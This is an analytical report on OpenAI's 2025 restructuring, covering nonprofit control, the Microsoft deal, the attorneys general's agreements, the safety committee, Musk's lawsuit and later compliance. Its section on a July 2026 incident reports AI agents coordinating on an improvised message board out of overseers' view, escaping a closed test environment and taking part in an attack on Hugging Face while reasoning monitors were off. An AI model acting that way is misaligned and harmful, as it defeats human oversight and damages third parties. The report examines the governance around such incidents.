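OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, and the final terms met some of these objections. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors. The attorneys general also obtained rules that bar directors from considering shareholders' financial interests in safety and security decisions. Bye's argument still applies to all the company's other decisions, including those on the prices Brundage had mentioned.

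| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board | The PBC | The PBC's board, which the Foundation appoints |
| What directors must put first | The charitable purpose | Nothing: they balance the mission with shareholders' and others' interests | The same balance, with special rules for safety and security |
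| Investors' profits | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| The nonprofit's financial interest | Undisclosed, but including profits above the caps | Shares at a "fair valuation" | 26% of the shares and a warrant |

Whitmer had opposed each version of the plan. On 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, he called the end of the nonprofit's exclusive control over AGI a "poignant loss" for the public, but still thought the final deal was far better than the original proposal, which he described as "flagrant misappropriation".

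### What Microsoft gained and gave up

OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement. Bye noted that Microsoft reportedly had the right to block the restructuring and was still negotiating in May 2025. Transformer's *What Ted Cruz’s SANDBOX Act would actually do* reported that the two companies announced a non-binding memorandum that September, and that OpenAI said its nonprofit would receive $100 billion in equity.

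In the final deal, Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, a stake worth $135 billion. It kept access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that reach human level, and to OpenAI's unreleased research until 2030 or the arrival of AGI, whichever comes first. It will reportedly keep receiving about 20% of OpenAI's revenue until AGI arrives. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power and got no rights to any devices OpenAI makes. OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services.

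These terms also took away the nonprofit board's power to end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. That power had allowed a charity to keep the most valuable technology OpenAI might ever build from its largest investor. Now an independent panel of experts must verify any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps its access whatever the panel decides. There is a reasonable case for the panel, since OpenAI's board had an obvious interest in declaring AGI early to escape an expensive contract. But Transformer found that neither the panel's procedure nor its definition of AGI was clear.

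### The shares, the caps and the warrant

The Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Caixin's *GPT Weekly* (2025) put the share held by current and former staff and other investors at 47% and valued the company at roughly $500 billion. Altman reportedly took no equity. All shareholders now hold ordinary shares, with no limit on what they can earn.

OpenAI's old cap on returns, 100 times an investor's stake, applied to its first round of outside investors. In 2019 OpenAI said it expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Transformer's articles describe a 100-times cap for investors in general, so they probably overstate what later investors could have earned.

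Suppose a first-round investor put $10 million into OpenAI, and the investor's share of the profits eventually came to $3 billion. Under the capped-profit structure, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the other $2 billion would have gone to the nonprofit. With ordinary shares, which have no cap, an investor whose stake grows to $3 billion keeps all of it. The Foundation gets none of that investor's gains, though its own shares also rise in value.

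So the nonprofit exchanged a claim that would have paid most if OpenAI were extremely successful for one that pays something if OpenAI has almost any success. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), by OpenAI's chair, presents this as an advantage because the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is a real advantage, since profits above a 100-times cap might have taken decades to appear, or never appeared, while the Foundation can start spending now and has committed an initial $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. But OpenAI's founders had set the caps for the case in which AGI makes some people extraordinarily rich, and in that case the nonprofit's new claim is probably worth much less than the old one.

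### Whether the nonprofit got enough

Nobody has settled what the nonprofit's old rights were worth. In late 2024, when reports put its future stake at about $37.5 billion, or 24% of the company, Transformer found that valuation experts could not tell whether OpenAI owed it closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. Chan Loui pointed out that OpenAI had told the tax authorities the nonprofit had no "controlled entities", which she thought probably meant it had a right to no more than half of the company's future profits. Half of the company's valuation at the time was $78.5 billion.

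The lawyers also disagreed about whether the nonprofit was owed money specifically for giving up control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at an investment firm, told Transformer that buyers had no legal obligation to pay for control separately. Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz thought that OpenAI had to compensate the nonprofit for everything of value it lost, including control. Investors evidently valued the removal of that control, since they made their $6.6 billion conditional on a new structure. *Why did Elon Musk just offer to buy control of OpenAI*, Lovely's article about Musk's February 2025 bid, quotes another UCLA expert, Michael Dorff, who said that if AGI were five years away, control of it could be worth "almost infinite" amounts.

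OpenAI avoided the hardest part of this question in May 2025 by deciding that the nonprofit would keep control. Altman wrote that the change was "not a sale", and that independent financial advisers would support the size of the nonprofit's stake. But the nonprofit still deserved compensation, because it gave up the profits above the caps and its directors' old duty no longer governs the business.

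Shortly before the deal closed, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a transaction at fair market value would leave the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. According to Transformer's account of his post, he reasoned that the nonprofit was selling its claim on a future in which AGI goes well and OpenAI makes trillions, and "shouldn't sell it cheap". Chan Loui's reading of the tax filing is hard to reconcile with a figure above half, so Mowshowitz's estimate probably gives heavy weight to the possibility of enormous profits. That is reasonable if one takes OpenAI's forecasts seriously, since the company tells investors that it expects to build AGI.

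OpenAI's defence rests on a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company hits a valuation target. OpenAI says the warrant positions the Foundation to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of the company's success. That claim depends on the warrant because Microsoft received slightly more ordinary shares than the Foundation. Whitmer said the warrant pays out if OpenAI's valuation rises tenfold in 15 years, which from $500 billion would mean about $5 trillion.

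A future in which OpenAI is worth $5 trillion is roughly the kind Mowshowitz had in mind, so a large enough warrant could answer much of his objection. OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant provides.

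## What the attorneys general secured and whether it holds

The attorneys general of Delaware and California probably did more to change OpenAI's plan than anyone else outside the company. OpenAI's founders incorporated the nonprofit in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those people, in OpenAI's case, as "all of humanity". OpenAI is based in California, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company cites a state law that makes him the main supervisor of charitable assets there, even when the charity comes from another state.

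Either attorney general could have gone to court to protect the charitable purpose. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish the restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Even a lawsuit that OpenAI expected to win could have cost it billions by delaying the restructuring past that deadline, so both offices had a strong bargaining position.

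Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024, soon after the first reports of the plan. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse it, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The review lasted more than a year.

### The campaign to block the plan

Three Nobel laureates, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, signed *Not for Private Gain*, the April 2025 letter to Bonta and Jennings. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig also signed, as did Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Lowe, two of the eight safety-minded staff whose departures Hashim had counted a year earlier.

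The signatories also argued that if the nonprofit gave up control, no elected official, including the attorneys general themselves, could enforce a duty to the public on the people building AGI. A state can enforce a charity's duty to its purpose, but only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for neglecting its public benefit, and shareholders rarely sue for lower profits.

To show why no price would be enough, they compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. They were right that the money could not have bought back the same influence. But the comparison overstates OpenAI's importance, because OpenAI has several close rivals and controlling it is therefore worth less than if it were the only lab.

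The signatories thought blocking the plan would not be enough, since the existing safeguards had not stopped management from proposing it. They also wanted the nonprofit's board to have the staff, budget and information to oversee a company with thousands of employees. The final agreements addressed this request only loosely, which has since become one of the main complaints about how they work.

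### OpenAI's defence and its subpoenas

On 15 May 2025, ten days after OpenAI agreed to keep nonprofit control, its lawyers sent Bonta a 13-page defence of the revised plan, which Garrison Lovely obtained and described in Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. The lawyers wrote that the plan resulted from "careful consideration" by the nonprofit's board, and that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the old structure. They said the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors and would have access to its technology and staff.

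The claim about investors is compatible with an earlier report that OpenAI's October 2024 funding round was oversubscribed, though Lovely thought the two contradicted each other. A round can attract more money than the company seeks even if some investors stay away.

The lawyers' claims about their critics were weaker. They named Musk nearly twenty times and suggested that opponents were echoing competitors who would gain from OpenAI's downfall. Musk does own a rival and was suing OpenAI, but an argument about charity law isn't weaker because he also makes it. The organisers of *Not for Private Gain* also told Obsolete that they had taken no money from Musk or any other competitor, and that none of their signatories worked for one.

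That summer, OpenAI began sending subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised it. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reported that one arrived on 19 August at the home of Tyler Johnston, founder and sole employee of the watchdog The Midas Project. Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, two of the groups behind *Not for Private Gain*, also received subpoenas. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported at least seven recipients, who called the demands overly broad and saw them as intimidation. The NBC article appears to be the one OpenAI complained about because a Tarbell fellow had written it.

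Transformer relayed the story in short briefing items and did not break it. In September 2025, Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* cited a San Francisco Standard report in which Encode's Nathan Calvin said OpenAI was in a "kind of paranoid bubble". A month later, *We're all behind The Curve* relayed Calvin's account of a sheriff's deputy coming to his house to demand his private messages about SB 53, a new California law that makes large AI developers publish their safety policies.

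Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit early on. According to The Decoder, he said OpenAI wanted to know about any conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that using a sheriff was standard procedure. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told The Decoder that any suggestion of an ulterior motive was "false and a distraction".

Kwon's explanation is a fair reason to ask who funds Encode, but a poor reason to demand Calvin's messages about a state law. Broad demands also burden small groups far more than large ones, and Encode had three staff (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). Whatever OpenAI intended, a group that size has good reason to hesitate to criticise a company that can make such demands of it.

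### What OpenAI agreed to

California's agreement is dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced Delaware's the next day. Both states agreed not to object to the restructuring if OpenAI kept a list of promises, but neither endorsed it. The organisers of *Not for Private Gain* count the promises as 20 concessions.

The most important commitment the attorneys general secured is that the PBC's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. This restores the old duty, but only for that type of decision. The rule clearly covers delaying a model because it might help hackers, but it may not cover lobbying against an AI law. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying.

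The nonprofit controls the PBC through Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint directors. It can also remove them, but Transformer was wrong to report that it alone has this power. The Delaware Department of Justice and the California Attorney General both use "sole" only for appointments. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's charter also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

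Investors are unlikely to manage this soon. As long as the nonprofit owns 26% of the shares, holders of about nine-tenths of the rest would have to vote together against it. This will become easier if OpenAI issues new shares and the nonprofit's percentage falls.

OpenAI also made promises that help the states enforce the rest. The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. California can take disputes to court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. These are stronger tools than a general power to sue a charity for straying from its purpose, because it is much easier to prove that a company missed a deadline than that its directors abandoned its mission.

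### The committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over OpenAI's models. Hashim described its original form in Transformer in May 2024, two weeks after the leaders of the Superalignment team resigned. Four directors led it (Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman), and five employees also belonged to it. Altman and his staff therefore held six of the nine seats on a committee whose first assignment was to evaluate their own safety processes over 90 days.

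Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs it. Under the agreements, the committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings. The committee can order safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A separate contract is supposed to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions.

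This is a much better design than the one Hashim described. But only the chair has to stay off the PBC's board, and the published terms don't prevent Altman, who is still a director of the nonprofit, from rejoining the committee as an ordinary member. A September 2024 board resolution sets out the full scope of the committee's authority, but OpenAI has not published it.

### Did the deal change much?

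Transformer questioned the deal because much of it seemed "largely consistent with the status quo" and because the boards of the nonprofit and the PBC were almost identical.

Transformer was right about the status quo when it came to the committee's power. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, so the states preserved an existing power. But the deal also ended the nonprofit's direct control over most business decisions and gave the attorneys general a contract and regular meetings. The organisers thought the two states might supervise OpenAI more actively than before, although the states now had authority over less of what it did.

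Not For Private Gain called the same deal "a substantial improvement", comparing it with the December 2024 plan. The organisers still considered the outcome "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission. Transformer sounded much harsher because it was comparing the deal with what OpenAI already had. Both were broadly right, since the attorneys general saved part of an arrangement that OpenAI had proposed to abolish.

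The overlap between the boards is the more serious problem. Kolter was the only nonprofit director not also on the PBC's board, and Transformer said the others "largely defer to Altman". In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, one of the organisers, said the overlap significantly undermined the nonprofit's power to hire and fire PBC directors. If the PBC's board neglected the mission, the nonprofit's directors would have to dismiss themselves. A single group also ran everything under the old structure, but its only duty was to the mission, whereas the directors now have two duties and must keep track of which one applies.

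Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". That goes too far, since the nonprofit's board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023. But its current members have shown no sign of wanting another fight like that.

OpenAI called its restructuring "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". This is at least defensible as a description of the documents, since few companies promise state officials that they will ignore their shareholders on safety. Transformer replied that the governance would have to be that strong to withstand the commercial pressures on the company.

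### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawsuit could have led a court to rule on the restructuring, but he lost because he sued too late. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the nine jurors deliberated for two hours after a three-week trial in Oakland. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed Musk's claims. He promised to appeal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI in the High-Stakes Trial*.

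The court dismissed the case without deciding whether Altman and Greg Brockman created a charitable trust through their early dealings with Musk, or whether they later violated it, which Fortune (2026) had identified as the main questions. The verdict therefore does not vindicate the restructuring. Six weeks earlier, Kwon had asked the two attorneys general to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

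The trial produced the best public evidence so far about the Safety and Security Committee. In a September 2026 review of the agreements, Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted Kolter's testimony that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. So the committee uses its power, but the public does not know which models it delayed or why.

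Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the organisers more cause for concern. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The remark proves little by itself because the question was about research, but Taylor did not mention that the nonprofit's committee is supposed to oversee the PBC's safety work.

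### The Hugging Face hack

The agreements met their hardest test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain set out how it happened:

1. In May, AI agents that OpenAI was supposed to be keeping apart began exchanging messages on an improvised message board. Staff noticed but did not grasp what it meant.
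2. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
3. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.
4. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI has tools that monitor its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it acknowledged that they were not running on these tests.

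The organisers rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors must consider only the mission on safety issues. "Potentially" is right because staff can misjudge a risk without putting profit first, and the rule binds directors, who may not have known about the warning signs.

The hack shows the limits of a power to stop releases, because the agents did their damage during testing, before any release. The committee could have insisted on better monitoring of the tests, but only if someone had told it about the problem. By September, OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone had, though it said the committee would oversee its investigation. Kolter and his colleagues are part-time, and the organisers found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. A committee like that depends heavily on employees willing to bring it bad news, which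 makes OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October more worrying.

### The record after nearly a year

Not For Private Gain also checked OpenAI's other promises. This was the position on the most important ones in September 2026:

| Promise | Organisers' rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them | Compliant | It still holds the Class N shares |
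| The committee can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about delays |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face hack and other incidents |
| The PBC gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of oversight staff, and no chief executive |
| Most PBC directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Altman is the only manager, but most directors have other ties to OpenAI's business or the AI sector |
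| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | OpenAI had until late October to name one |
| The PBC publishes an annual report on its mission | To be determined | The first was due soon |

The organisers opposed the restructuring from the start, and several of their lower ratings reflect a lack of public information more than proof of a breach. But they credited OpenAI where they could, and their complaint about the boards is easy to check. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

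OpenAI responded to the hack by promising new safeguards and slowing its training of new models. In August it also said it would update its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. It had last revised the framework in April 2025. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The organisers objected that OpenAI was writing its rules after an emergency, when the framework was meant to set them in advance.

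The public knows even less about what the attorneys general have done. Bonta said in 2025 that his office would be "keeping a close eye on OpenAI", and Jennings said hers was "not shy" about going to court. But neither the states nor OpenAI has published anything about how often they meet or what they discuss.

In *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, a 2026 commentary, Hashim called it "a positive development" that OpenAI had promised to help get a state AI bill, SB 315, enacted and had made statements distancing itself from Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against AI regulation. But he allowed that OpenAI's head of public affairs might simply be "reading the room". Laws like SB 315 would help with the problem of the overlapping boards because they would not rely on OpenAI's directors to police themselves.

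An IPO, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner, will put more pressure on the agreements. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's special shares and the committee's powers will survive it. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the nonprofit's board may choose to give up those shares. The state must get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, which would give Bonta's office time to go to court but no veto.
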